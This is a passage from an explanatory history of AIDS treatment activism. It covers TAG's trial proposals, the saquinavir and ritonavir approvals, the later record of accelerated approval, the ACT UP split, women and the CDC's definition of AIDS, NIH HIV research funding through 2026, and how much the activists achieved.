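By 1994 the Treatment Action Group (TAG) thought the markers had misled everyone. The next drugs in line were protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. Hoffmann-La Roche, the maker of ddC, hoped for accelerated approval of its protease inhibitor, saquinavir, based on a single 24-week study.

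TAG wanted a "large simple trial" first, with up to 5,000 patients. Such a trial counts illnesses and deaths, and keeps costs down by having loose entry rules and collecting little information about each patient. With 2,500 people per arm, investigators could detect a fall in the death rate from 8 percent to 6 percent. The trial would also show whether new tests for the amount of virus in the blood predicted who fell ill. Meanwhile, Roche would supply saquinavir through expanded access. TAG also complained that accelerated approval rewarded companies for producing near-copies of AZT, and that some companies were avoiding the follow-up studies they owed. TAG member Spencer Cox questioned whether it was "empowerment" for patients to pay heavily for drugs, put up with the side effects and have to take the company's word that the drugs worked.

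Project Inform circulated a statement defending accelerated approval, and activist groups around the country signed it. Brenda Lein, by now at Project Inform, answered hotline calls from people who wanted the drugs, and she thought the New Yorkers had lost touch with patients. G'dali Braverman of ACT UP/Golden Gate in San Francisco said activists could start trying to think like scientists and forget that patients needed an option now. Other defenders of accelerated approval argued that small companies could not afford long trials, so a stricter rule would drive them out of AIDS research. But many TAG members had HIV themselves, and said they wanted "access and answers".

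More than forty groups spoke when the FDA's advisers met in September 1994. Some activists from the Midwest and the South said that activists from neither coast represented them. Kessler promised clearer guidelines for companies but kept accelerated approval, and the agency did not require the trial TAG wanted. In late 1995 it approved saquinavir for use with other drugs, based on CD4 counts and virus levels.

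TAG's plan depended on a generous expanded access programme, which was not available in 1995. Protease inhibitors were hard to make, and patients needed large amounts. When Roche and two competitors held lotteries that summer, 18,500 people applied for about 3,600 places. Under TAG's proposal, most of those who missed out would have had to join the trial or wait.

However, TAG was right to call the evidence "lukewarm". The body absorbed only about 4 percent of each dose of the original saquinavir, and Roche released a better-absorbed version in 1997. Later trials showed that the drug delayed illness when patients took it with other drugs. But people who started on the weak version risked developing virus that was resistant to stronger drugs of the same kind.

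### Ritonavir

Abbott, one of Roche's competitors, ran a trial much closer to what TAG wanted, and Cox helped design it. Its investigators gave 1,090 people with advanced disease either a placebo or ritonavir, another protease inhibitor. Participants could keep taking AZT or d4T, so nobody had to give up treatment to join.

During the trial, 4.8 percent of the people on ritonavir died (roughly 26), compared with 8.4 percent of those on placebo (roughly 46). If the drug did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in sixty. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval in March 1996 because the company had already shown that the drug saved lives. Saquinavir had received accelerated approval only about three months earlier.

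This undercuts Martin Delaney's 1991 claim that trials counting deaths were becoming impossible. But ritonavir was well suited to such a trial, because the drug was powerful and the patients were very ill.

### From CD4 counts to viral load

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. By the mid-1990s, new laboratory methods let researchers measure it accurately, and they discovered that the virus was never really dormant. Every day the body destroyed hundreds of millions of virus particles, and infected cells produced hundreds of millions more. David Ho, a leading HIV researcher, concluded that a virus copying itself this fast would soon produce a mutant resistant to any single drug. He argued that doctors should use several strong drugs at once, because the virus would then need several mutations together to resist them.

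Fauci, who had been the best-known supporter of CD4 counts, thought viral load was a fundamentally better marker. A drug like AZT or ritonavir acts on the virus first, and the immune system benefits as a result, so viral load measures the drug's effect more directly than the CD4 count does. TAG warned that frustrated scientists had found "a new toy". The statistician Stephen Lagakos was optimistic about viral load, but complained that some supporters overstated the case and that test makers were trying to sell large numbers of kits at $500 each.

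Researchers settled the question by comparing viral loads with illnesses across many trials. Patients whose viral load dropped more became ill less often, and this was true for different drugs. In July 1997 the FDA's advisers supported using viral load to judge HIV drugs. Under the agency's 2002 guidance, a company could get accelerated approval with viral load results after about 24 weeks and full approval with results after about 48.

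Trials that counted illnesses and deaths supported the change. In ACTG 320, investigators gave 1,156 people with low CD4 counts two older drugs, with or without the protease inhibitor indinavir, which the FDA had approved in 1996 based on markers. They stopped the trial early in 1997, when 6 percent of those on three drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those on two.

The CD4 count later proved misleading for interleukin-2, a protein that makes T cells multiply. In the ESPRIT trial, more than 4,000 people took HIV drugs either with or without it. Those who received it averaged about 160 more CD4 cells, over five times the difference in Concorde, but they were no less likely to die or to catch opportunistic infections. This result supported Ellenberg's warning and the advisers' cautious decision to accept CD4 counts only for drugs related to AZT.

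### Accelerated approval after the AIDS drugs

After the 1990s, most drugs approved under the accelerated approval rule treated cancer, and companies often finished the confirmatory trials late. In 2003 the FDA's cancer advisers had to review seven drugs, approved for eight uses, whose confirmatory trials were still incomplete. Mayer (2005), in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, explains that companies had trouble recruiting patients once the drug was available by prescription.

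Mayer, a breast cancer patient advocate, attended the 2002 meeting where FDA advisers considered gefitinib, a lung cancer drug. In two small trials it had shrunk tumours in about 10 percent of patients, 20 people in all, and some of them came to testify. Large trials had already found no benefit from adding it to chemotherapy. The advisers recommended approval anyway, and the drug's maker, AstraZeneca, ran its confirming trial overseas, where it could still find volunteers. The trial failed, and the FDA restricted the drug to patients who were already benefiting. By then other researchers had found a mutation in the tumours of most people who responded, and in 2015 the FDA approved gefitinib for patients with that mutation. As with ddC, the early evidence reflected a real effect, but the company had tested and sold the drug without knowing which patients it helped.

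Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a more systematic count in *JAMA* in 2024, covering 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up.

| What had happened to the approval | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA had converted it to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still awaiting an answer | 7 | 15% |

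Only 20 of the 46, or 43 percent, had shown in a confirming trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had confirmed 29 because it often accepted a second marker as evidence, such as the time before a tumour grew. An activist who hears that the agency has "confirmed" a drug should therefore ask what the confirming trial measured. Liu and his colleagues also found that companies were withdrawing failed drugs sooner, after about 3.6 years compared with almost ten for earlier approvals. Successful drugs were taking longer to confirm, about 3.6 years instead of 1.6.

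Even after a confirming trial failed, withdrawing a drug could take years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results from the confirming trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the company contested the withdrawal, and the agency did not force the drug off the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over these drugs. The agency may now require a company to have its confirming trial under way before approval, which in 1992 it had only expected. Companies must report on their progress every six months, and failing to pursue a trial diligently violates the law. Congress also shortened the procedure for withdrawing a drug. In January 2025 the FDA proposed that a trial would count as under way if it had a realistic completion date, a credible plan for meeting that date, and patients already enrolled.

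### What to settle before accepting weaker evidence

Activists had their greatest influence before approval, when companies and officials wanted their support. Barr had admitted that accepting CD4 counts might prove a mistake, but nobody had written down what would count as a mistake or what would happen if they found one. The later trials suggest several things an advocate should get in writing before approval.

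By the time a drug is approved, the confirming trial should already have most of its patients, as NIAID's ddI and ddC trials did. If the trial has barely begun, advocates can ask that approval wait until enrolment reaches an agreed number, or that the company recruit where the drug is not yet on sale. They should also agree on the outcome that will count, such as deaths or serious illnesses, so that a company can't use one marker to confirm another.

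A trial's plan should state who the drug is for and which groups the investigators will analyse separately. It should also limit use of the marker to the kind of drug that justified it. If Fischl's team had published its plan and everyone had agreed to it, the argument in Berlin would have been shorter. A sensible plan would have separated patients by how long they had taken AZT, since resistance was already a known risk.

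Approval should have an end date. Under the present rule, the FDA must act to remove a drug, against opposition from the company earning money from it and patients who believe in it. If approval expired unless the company produced the agreed result, the company would lose sales by delaying. Patients who were clearly benefiting could keep getting the drug, as they did with gefitinib.

Advocates may sometimes have to refuse to support something until it has been tested. In the 1990s the National Breast Cancer Coalition would not campaign for access to bone marrow transplants before trials had tested them, and many people thought the coalition was uncaring. By the end of the decade more than 20,000 American women had received transplants, with no benefit. Mayer, who lost two friends after transplants, writes that the coalition's position eventually won it respect.

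## Changing what government research paid for, and the split in ACT UP

Accelerated approval helped only with drugs that companies had already taken to the FDA. Activists in New York had seen this limit before the rule existed. In June 1990, at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco, ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee handed out a new edition of its research agenda. The committee complained that the ACTG was spending its money on "massive Phase II trials" of AZT and its close relatives, while hardly any other compounds had reached Phase I. It listed sixty compounds that worked against HIV in the test tube but had not yet been tested in people.

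### The receding bottleneck

The committee had noticed that each time activists cleared an obstacle, the worst delay turned out to be a step earlier. Activists had begun with the FDA's approval process and then moved on to the rules of NIAID's trials. Now, the committee wrote, the bottleneck "seems to recede towards the beginning of the process", where a compound goes from test tubes and animals into its first human patients.

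Faster approval could not be enough. Suppose companies start testing two useful drugs a year, and each takes eight years to reach pharmacies. If regulators and investigators cut that to five, every drug arrives three years sooner, and for a while patients get six drugs they would otherwise still be waiting for. After that, new drugs again arrive at two a year unless someone starts testing more of them.

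The list of sixty was weaker than the argument. Suramin and soluble CD4 had both worked in the test tube but failed in patients. Activists had high hopes for the next new drugs, nevirapine and two Merck compounds known as the "L drugs", which blocked reverse transcriptase in a different way from AZT. But by late 1991 investigators had found that the virus could become resistant to such drugs within days or weeks. Nevirapine became useful only years later, in combination with other drugs.

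Activists also hoped for a drug that would block tat, a protein HIV needs to copy itself quickly. Hoffmann-La Roche had the only one in development. In May 1991 it put off the first human trial without a clear explanation, then offered to sell the drug, then changed its mind. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* pointed out that any company could have used known screening methods to look for tat inhibitors, yet the whole industry seemed to be waiting for Roche's results. Martin Delaney of Project Inform proposed that the government seize the drug, as it seizes land for a highway. When investigators finally gave it to patients, it had no effect on the virus. James had a good point about how few approaches the industry was trying, but this delay probably caused no deaths.

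Activists blamed the people who chose NIAID's trials. Paul Volberding, Margaret Fischl, Douglas Richman and a few other specialists in antiviral drugs dominated the committees that decided which studies the ACTG would fund, and those committees tended to choose the kind of study their members ran. Mark Harrington wrote that the government had put more than a quarter of a billion dollars into the network, which had "managed only to test old drugs inefficiently and new drugs not at all". Researchers who worked on opportunistic infections, which killed most patients, got much less funding.

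The conflict of interest was real, but the big trials were useful. One of them, ACTG 175, later showed that adding ddI to AZT saved lives. The activists' better complaint was that a network that spent nearly everything on one family of drugs would learn a lot about those drugs but have nothing to offer if they all proved weak.

### The NIH protest and the seats on the committees

A demonstration against the NIH was harder to organise than one against the FDA. James observed that the public could easily picture the FDA as the villain keeping drugs from patients, while complaints about the NIH depended on scientific judgments that most people could not assess. On 21 May 1990 about a thousand people from around the country demonstrated at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, and some occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the ACTG. The demonstrators' slogan was "Ten years, one billion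 dollars, one drug, big deal." Police arrested 82 of them.

Before the protest, Peter Staley had suggested dinner with Anthony Fauci to warn him about it and assure him that they could still talk afterwards. Fauci told the *New York Times* he was surprised to hear "irrational" language in the street from people he had worked with in meetings. A month later, at the San Francisco conference, he argued from the podium that some activists understood clinical trials better than many scientists could imagine. The *Los Angeles Times* (1990) described unusual harmony there among scientists, officials and activists until ACT UP protested in the closing minutes.

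The activists wanted seats on the ACTG's committees. Fauci had been fairly relaxed about this since 1989, when he asked Hoth to get the investigators used to the idea, but the investigators were uneasy. One asked Hoth what would happen to a serious discussion of a promising drug if the room included somebody who thought peptide T, an unproven treatment with a following among patients, was "the greatest thing since sliced bread". The concern was fair, since a patient representative could be as badly informed as anyone else. But one poorly informed member among many can waste a committee's time without controlling its decisions.

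NIAID first offered an advisory panel, the Community Constituency Group, which would meet with the ACTG every quarter. The activists rejected this, and after the protest Fauci gave in. The ACTG opened all its meetings, and each of the panel's 22 original members got a regular seat on a committee, including the executive committee, which made the final decisions. In exchange, Fauci wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric. He said that people trying to get into the system might have to modify their methods, but did not have to become "Uncle Toms". Padamsee records that other federal agencies also began admitting patient representatives around this time.

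### Reading the grants

The seats gave activists a say in the ACTG, which received a small part of the NIH's AIDS spending. Most of the rest went to laboratory scientists, and nobody outside the agency clearly understood how they were using it.

NIH had asked an expert committee to study the balance, management and resources of its AIDS research programme. The committee's report, *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (National Academies, 1991), found that basic research, which investigates how the virus and the body work without aiming at an immediate treatment, had fallen from about 43 percent of NIH's AIDS spending in 1983 to 31 percent in 1990. The committee recommended more money overall. Its instructions allowed it to evaluate the research itself in detail, but it decided not to, because that would have required groups of experts from many fields and more time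 and money than it had.

Gregg Gonsalves and Harrington, by this time members of TAG, then read every grant through which the NIH paid for AIDS research and asked whether together they made a sensible programme. They presented the result, *AIDS Research at the NIH* (Gonsalves and Harrington 1992), at the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam on 20 July 1992. In the introduction, they wrote that since 1987 the activist critique had "worked its way back" from drug approval to expanded access and then to trial design. But HIV kept spreading, and they now thought activists had to learn the whole $800 million programme. The ACTG was only an eighth of it and could not test a cure until somebody else had discovered one.

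Their case for basic research rested on how little anyone knew about the disease. In 1989 David Baltimore, a Nobel-winning virologist, and Mark Feinberg had written that scientists were quickly learning what each of the virus's roughly 10,000 genetic building blocks did, but remained largely ignorant of how AIDS develops in a person. As a result, researchers disagreed about treatments. Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine, was working on a vaccine to strengthen the immune response of people who already had HIV. Others thought HIV did its damage by overstimulating the immune system, in which case his vaccine might make patients worse. Trials could test treatments one at a time, but that was an expensive way to choose between theories.

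Gonsalves and Harrington acknowledged that activists could claim expertise in clinical trials because they and their friends had been in them, but that most had no similar expertise in molecular biology. They hoped only to be "catalysts" for better-coordinated research and to press Congress for money. They also had help from inside the NIH. In their acknowledgments, they gave their "warmest thanks" there to staff of its Office of AIDS Research, the small office that was supposed to coordinate AIDS work across the agency. Those staff were among the few people who knew where all the money went, but they were hardly neutral, since strengthening their office became the main reform to come out of the report.

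The July report had more effect on Congress than on laboratories. Bill Clinton, who had promised to make AIDS research a priority, won the presidency in November 1992, and TAG followed up in December with *Reforming the NIH AIDS Research Program* (1992). Senator Ted Kennedy based an amendment to the NIH's authorisation bill on the July report, and the amendment became part of the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The act also wrote into law the requirement that NIH trials include women and minorities.

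Until then Fauci had run the Office of AIDS Research alongside NIAID, with little power over the other institutes. The act made the office responsible for planning and budgeting AIDS research across the whole NIH. It also requires the office to estimate every year how much money AIDS research needs "without regard to the probability that such amounts will be appropriated", as quoted in the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Fiscal Year 2027 NIH HIV/AIDS Professional Judgment Budget* (2026). Officials normally have to defend the president's budget in public, even if they disagree with it, but this clause obliges the office to publish its own figure as well. In 1994 William Paul, an immunologist, became the office's first director under the new law.

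In February 1995 the NIH appointed more than a hundred outside experts to do the review that the 1991 committee had thought too big to attempt, and to report to the office's advisory council. Arnold Levine, a biologist at Princeton, led the panel, which included company researchers and representatives of people with HIV. In its March 1996 report, the panel urged the NIH to give more of its AIDS money to projects that scientists proposed themselves, and to rebuild its vaccine programme. Vaccine spending roughly doubled by the end of the decade, but researchers still have no working HIV vaccine.

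By then the NIH was spending $1.4 billion a year on AIDS research, about 75 percent more than when Gonsalves and Harrington read the grants. The agency's whole budget grew by about a third over the same years, so general growth explains less than half of the increase. The two activists had asked for more money and better coordination, but coordination is harder to measure. The office could draw up a plan and move some money between institutes, but it still depended on scientists to have good ideas and reviewers to recognise them.

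### Women and the definition of AIDS

Another campaign was over the government's definition of AIDS. In the 1980s, the CDC had based its definition largely on the infections it saw in gay men, so a woman with HIV could be dying of pelvic inflammatory disease or cervical cancer without officially having AIDS. The definition helped determine who got disability benefits, and officials used the number of cases to judge who was at risk.

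Women in ACT UP described a circular problem. The CDC would not add women's illnesses to its definition of AIDS because no data showed that HIV made those illnesses worse. Researchers had no such data because most trials excluded women who could become pregnant, and investigators who did admit women gave them no pelvic examinations. This undone science was hard to remedy because the lack of evidence the CDC cited was largely a result of other agencies' rules.

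In October 1990, two hundred protesters went to Washington with posters that read "Women don't get AIDS / they just die from it". The lawyer Theresa McGovern sued on behalf of nineteen New Yorkers who could not get benefits. Katrina Haslip, who had HIV and had been in prison, became one of the campaign's best-known speakers. As a first concession, the CDC proposed counting anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 200 as having AIDS. McGovern rejected this as inadequate because many women arrived in hospital without having had an HIV test, let alone a CD4 count.

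The CDC revised the definition in January 1993, a month after Haslip died. It kept the threshold of 200 and added three illnesses: invasive cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and repeated bouts of pneumonia. Later that year the Clinton administration made it easier for women with HIV to qualify for disability benefits. Reported cases in adults more than doubled in 1993, and rose more steeply among women than men.

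Most of the new cases met the definition through the CD4 count, the criterion McGovern had thought too weak, and very few through cervical cancer. She may still have been right about the women she represented, since a count of reported cases leaves out people no doctor has tested. The new definition also did not itself provide treatment. Sarah Schulman, a writer and member of ACT UP New York who later recorded its history, notes that all but one of the group's HIV-positive women had died by 2001, according to a Schneps Media review of her book.

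### The dispute over meeting officials

The women who ran this campaign had less access to officials than the men of the Treatment and Data Committee. Schulman told Ordower, in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, that they fought for two years to get a meeting with Fauci, and that it went badly. Maxine Wolfe of the Women's Caucus recalled that it took a sit-in at Hoth's office, constant telephone calls, letters threatening another sit-in, and a protest against him in front of 5,000 of his colleagues. Their pressure produced a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990, which was tense and angry. As it ended, three of the women ran into men from the Treatment and Data Committee in the hotel lobby who were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

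Members of the women's group then proposed that ACT UP New York stop all face-to-face meetings with government officials for six months. Harrington could not believe it. He recalled that ACT UP had demanded a seat at the table for years, and that as soon as it had one, "there was a faction in ACT UP that didn't want us to claim it".

The proposal was less strange than he made it sound, because officials could satisfy the activists they found easiest to deal with and put off the rest, and a pause would have ended that advantage. But a pause starting early in 1991 would have covered months when the FDA was deciding whether to accept CD4 counts, and the new committee members would have had to miss the ACTG meetings they had just won the right to attend. A narrower rule against meeting any official who refused to meet the women would have used the men's access to get the women meetings too.

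Fauci and Hoth had asked for Community Constituency Group members from many populations, including racial minorities, women, people who injected drugs and people with haemophilia. For some, this was their first chance to raise concerns with federal scientists. The experienced activists wanted to discuss trials and told the newcomers to get up to speed. David Barr remembered that one member might have AIDS and know a lot about living with it but never have seen a clinical trial, while Harrington and Delaney sat at the other end of the table. At a conference of treatment activists, critics said the New York committee's programme took a "white male" approach, focusing on new drugs and ignoring how people would pay for them.

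These differences became a public quarrel over ACTG 076, the trial of AZT in pregnant women. At one ACTG committee meeting, members of the New York Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked the plan as unethical and bad science, partly because it seemed to value the fetus above the woman. Several African-American women who were helping run the study denounced them. Some black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group then called ACT UP racist, and the meeting ended in chaos.

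The critics had a real objection, and the FDA's advisers partly accepted it. But the trial also answered a question that mattered to the same women, by showing that AZT could protect their babies from HIV. Drug treatment in pregnancy has since greatly reduced the number of babies born with the virus.

Learning the science had also created a gap within the movement. One member who stayed in ACT UP described a Treatment and Data meeting around 1990 where the core group talked in acronyms and complained of overwork while twenty or thirty people sat silently at the back. Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist who wanted to discuss alternative treatments, said a prominent East Coast activist told him to leave the room at a meeting of the Community Constituency Group. He thought the treatment activists had become a wall between people like him and the establishment, and that he had only been doing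 what they had done a few years earlier.

### The split

The San Francisco chapter split first. It had grown quickly after the 1990 conference, and it made decisions by consensus, so one objector could block any proposal. Some members, mostly gay white men with HIV, wanted to concentrate on getting drugs to patients. Others, including many of the women and people of colour, also wanted to fight inequality in American health care. The first group left in late 1990 and formed ACT UP/Golden Gate. The chapters in Chicago and Portland split soon afterwards.

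In New York, about a dozen members of the Treatment and Data Committee left in January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Annals of Crisis* explains that they were determined to focus on research and treatment, and that infighting was getting in the way when many members were sick or dying. ACT UP's weekly meetings were open to anyone, and Barr said of running a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room that "you can only do it for so long."

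TAG was smaller and more exclusive, but it kept protesting. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* dates the split to 22 January. Five days later, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company in Massachusetts over the price of foscarnet, a treatment for an infection that was blinding people with AIDS.

Wolfe accused TAG's members of serving themselves and of betraying ACT UP by separating medicine from politics. According to the Schneps Media review, Schulman thinks TAG's departure signalled ACT UP's decline. In her interview with Ordower, she also gives TAG's founders credit. She argues that the men who dealt with officials and companies did well partly because they resembled the people they met with. Many of the older left-wing members who had wanted universal health care had died. She objects that the insiders planned demonstrations partly to win themselves meetings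 and kept this from the protesters. She thinks things might have ended differently if the protesters had known.

Gould, a sociologist who belonged to ACT UP for years, explains more fully how the two sides came to mistrust each other in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History*. She argues that access to scientists in 1989 and 1990 changed what some members thought the movement was for. Once they saw a chance of getting drugs sooner, they began to see the fight against AIDS as only a fight for new drugs. When others raised the exclusion of women from trials, or AIDS in black communities, these members asked, "What does this have to do with AIDS?"

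Gould attributes this partly to race, sex and class. Middle-class men with insurance and housing mainly needed a drug that worked, while poorer patients also needed a doctor. Barr, who helped found TAG, largely agreed with her about the motives. He thought many of these men were used to a system that looked after them and were enraged to find that it did not care if they died, so when others broadened the agenda, they saw it as a threat to abandon them again. Tim Miller of the Chicago chapter attributed it to desperation. He said that people who said they had no time for prisoners or women with AIDS were right that their own time was short, and that many of them died.

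She also rejects the view that ACT UP was simply racist, because that view ignores the members, many of them women and people of colour, who got the CDC to change its definition of AIDS and fought for needle exchanges and housing. Her account explains the infighting that TAG complains of more than it contradicts TAG's account. She thinks the members never dealt with the fear behind the infighting, and argued as if they disagreed only about politics.

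Each side in the dispute over priorities was right about a different obstacle. In 1992 even a patient with excellent insurance could not buy a drug that would keep him alive for long, so better research was the most urgent need for everyone. But the 1991 review of the NIH, published by National Academies Press, had found that some of the hardest-hit groups were missing from trials because their members had no insurance and could not pay for medical care. Poverty was holding back research as well as treatment. And once good drugs existed, patients who could not get them would still die.

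Once independent of ACT UP, TAG faced a different problem, money. In 1992 Project Inform accepted $150,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, to replace its computers. TAG took a small donation from the company and arranged for it to give $1 million to the American Foundation for AIDS Research for community trials. Staley said that if he had to "take money from the devil" to save his life, he would. Opponents of AZT called the money a blood payment. Two years later TAG showed some independence from drug companies by asking for stricter testing of new drugs than they wanted. Other activists were furious. Thomas (1994), in *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*, quoted a doctor who said at an ACT UP New York meeting that he had not seen such bad feeling in years.

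### HIV research money in 2025 and 2026

The Office of AIDS Research still plans the NIH's spending on HIV research, which was $3.29 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The 2026 budget is the same. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so this buys only modestly more than $1.4 billion did then. President Donald Trump's administration had asked for $1.91 billion for 2026, according to the Office of AIDS Research, but Congress did not agree to the cut.

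The administration has asked for $2.69 billion for 2027, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026). That is 18 percent less than the 2026 budget and, after inflation, less than the 1996 budget. In August 2026 the same office published the independent estimate that the 1993 law requires, which put the need at $1.06 billion, or 32 percent, more than the 2026 budget. Congress has not yet decided on the 2027 budget.

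The request would also change what the money is for:

| Purpose | 2025 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | $1,154m | $930m | −19% |
| Developing and testing prevention, treatments and cures | $1,424m | $884m | −38% |
| Implementation science | $258m | $460m | +78% |
| Researchers' training and facilities | $452m | $416m | −8% |
| Total | $3,288m | $2,690m | −18% |

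Implementation science studies how to get existing tests and drugs to the people who need them. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *NIH Strategic Plan for HIV and HIV-Related Research* makes it the overriding priority until 2030. The plan's figures, cited in Simon Collins's *New US HIV research plan* (2026), make a serious argument for this. Of every 100 Americans with HIV, 34 are not in regular care and 43 do not have the virus under control, although daily pills can control it in nearly everyone. The worst bottleneck in the United States is now getting treatment to patients, which is at the opposite end of the process from the bottleneck Gonsalves and Harrington identified and close to where their opponents in ACT UP had wanted to work.

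Collins, who writes for the British treatment charity HIV i-Base, objects that the plan pays for this by turning away from basic and clinical science, as if the present drugs were good enough. He also points out that officials reviewed the recommendations for "alignment with administration priorities" before publishing them. Staff at the NIH Office of AIDS Research told its advisory council in June 2026 that the council's scientific priorities remained intact, according to the office's *Highlights* (2026) of that meeting. The budget request supports Collins, because it shows which lines would shrink.

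The trial networks have had a worse year than the budget suggests. The ACTG, which now stands for Advancing Clinical Therapeutics Globally, is one of four networks that share more than $300 million a year through seven-year grants ending on 30 November 2027. The government promised to invite applications for the next round by 25 August 2026 but did not. In October the NIH told the networks to pause any trial that had not yet enrolled patients and could not finish before the grants ended, according to Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits 'pause'*.

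The NIH finally published the invitations on 20 November, with applications due by 9 March 2027. Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) credits two years of work by activists, researchers and congressional staff. Harrington, who now runs the organisation, added that it still had to secure full funding for all four networks. According to Save HIV Funding's *Long Delayed Funding Notification for NIH-Funded HIV Clinical Trials Networks is Released* (2026), advocates had raised the delay with the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, only the day before. NIH officials were already working on the documents in April, so that conversation is very unlikely to have produced them, but months of complaint may well have helped to get them released.

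Patients still sit on research advisory committees, but there are fewer of them. The health department closed 75 of its advisory committees in 2025, 49 of them at the NIH, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. The Office of AIDS Research kept its council, and at the council's June 2026 meeting the founder of SisterLove, a women's HIV organisation, argued that patients should help set research priorities as well as take part in trials. She also discussed a cure programme named after the activist Martin Delaney. In September, the prevention group AVAC (2026) warned that a planned reorganisation of NIAID would disrupt the institute's work with communities.

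The expert panels that write the federal HIV treatment guidelines also include patients. In June 2025 NIH (2025) told panel members that the Office of AIDS Research would stop supporting the guidelines within a year and look for another agency to take them over. The panels were still working in the summer of 2026, and on 21 October NIH's *The HHS Panel on Antiretroviral Guidelines for Adults and Adolescents With HIV* advertised for new community members to join the adult panel.

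## Working out how much the activists caused

By 1996 the government had met many of the activists' demands, and deaths from AIDS were falling for the first time. It doesn't follow that the activists caused both. Matthews and Iltis, for example, attribute four changes in federal drug rules between 1987 and 1992 to direct activism, including protests at FDA headquarters. But the FDA announced the earliest of the four, the Treatment IND, in March 1987, when ACT UP was only just forming and well before the big protest at FDA headquarters in October 1988. ACT UP can have had very little to do with that change, though Project Inform had been lobbying the agency for longer and may have helped.

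### Four questions

It is safer to take one change at a time and ask:

- Who proposed it first?
- Who else wanted it, and could they have got it without the activists?
- Did it follow the pressure, and how quickly?
- Did it help patients?

Whether activists caused a change seldom has a yes-or-no answer, because most of the ideas were already in circulation and would probably have won eventually. It is more useful to estimate how much sooner they won because activists pushed. The estimate should also include demands that activists pressed and lost, such as a ban on placebos, the seizure of Hoffmann-La Roche's tat inhibitor, and TAG's large trial of saquinavir, since looking only at the victories would overrate pressure as a method.

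The price of AZT is a simple case. On 14 September 1989 Peter Staley and several other members of ACT UP slipped into the New York Stock Exchange, chained themselves to a balcony and unfurled a banner reading "Sell Wellcome". Four days later Burroughs Wellcome cut the price by 20 percent, to about $6,400 a year. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But members of Congress were also attacking the price, and the ACTG 019 result that August meant the company could expect many more customers, so it could lower the price and still do well. Some cut was likely even without the protest, but the protest probably determined when the company acted and perhaps how much it cut.

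### Allies who wanted a weaker FDA

Conservatives had been attacking the FDA for years before ACT UP existed. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page, people in the Reagan White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that the agency kept useful drugs off the market and that Congress should repeal the 1962 law requiring proof that a drug works. In Epstein's account, the alliance between them and the AIDS activists was usually tacit but sometimes open. *AIDS Treatment News* recommended a Heritage report called "Red Tape for the Dying", and Project Inform worked on a regulatory proposal with a conservative policy group. David Barr recalled that the New York activists worried about helping the deregulators but went ahead anyway.

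The deregulators had power that the activists lacked. The FDA's 1988 rule on faster approval came out within days of the demonstration at its headquarters, but Vice President George Bush, who chaired a White House task force on cutting regulation, had asked the agency for it that summer. Three years later, when Bush was president, a council led by Vice President Dan Quayle quickly endorsed conditional approval.

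An earlier campaign suggests that conservative support was not enough. In the 1970s cancer patients, some connected with the ultraconservative John Birch Society, demanded access to laetrile, an extract of apricot kernels. They too argued that dying people should be free to choose. They got public hearings and took their case to the Supreme Court, but the Court sided with the FDA in 1979, and the requirement to prove that drugs work stayed in place. Laetrile's supporters had no body of researchers on their side and did not offer to help test the drug.

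Britain is a rougher comparison. Its Conservative government also liked deregulation, but AIDS activism there was quieter, and British regulators refused to license ddI on the basis of CD4 counts. British doctors were also more sceptical of new treatments and had far fewer AIDS patients, so activism doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, the comparison fits the view that American conservatives and activists needed each other. Conservatives made the White House receptive, while activists gave deregulation a group of supporters whom liberals in Congress found very hard to refuse.

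The deregulators did not get what they most wanted, because accelerated approval kept controlled trials and required more of them. That was closer to the activists' proposal than to repeal. David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, also had his own reasons for adopting accelerated approval. Michael Botkin, who covered AIDS treatment for a San Francisco gay newspaper, thought Kessler was pleasing activists and deregulators with faster approval while placating consumer groups with a campaign on food labelling. Botkin also thought Kessler approved ddC partly to stop the buyers clubs from selling it.

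### User fees and review times

The FDA became much faster at approving drugs in the 1990s, mainly because the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of October 1992 let it charge drug companies. The average time to approve a new drug fell from about 31 months in the eight years before the act to about 21 months from 1993 to 1996. Over the same periods, the average number of drugs approved each year rose from 24 to 32.

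The FDA had asked for fees for decades. Drug companies had resisted because they feared the government would keep the money without speeding anything up. They changed their minds when the agency agreed to deadlines and the fees were set to add to its funding from Congress instead of replacing it. A company paid about $100,000 for each application in 1993, plus yearly charges on its factories and products. Over the first eight years, according to Congress's auditors, the number of reviewers rose by 77 percent, and the median review time for an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months to 14.

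AIDS groups lobbied for the law, and their protests had helped make slow reviews a scandal. But the FDA and the industry wrote its terms, and both had a large stake in it. The FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a company $10 million. The activists probably caused only a small part of this change, even though it helped patients with many other diseases.

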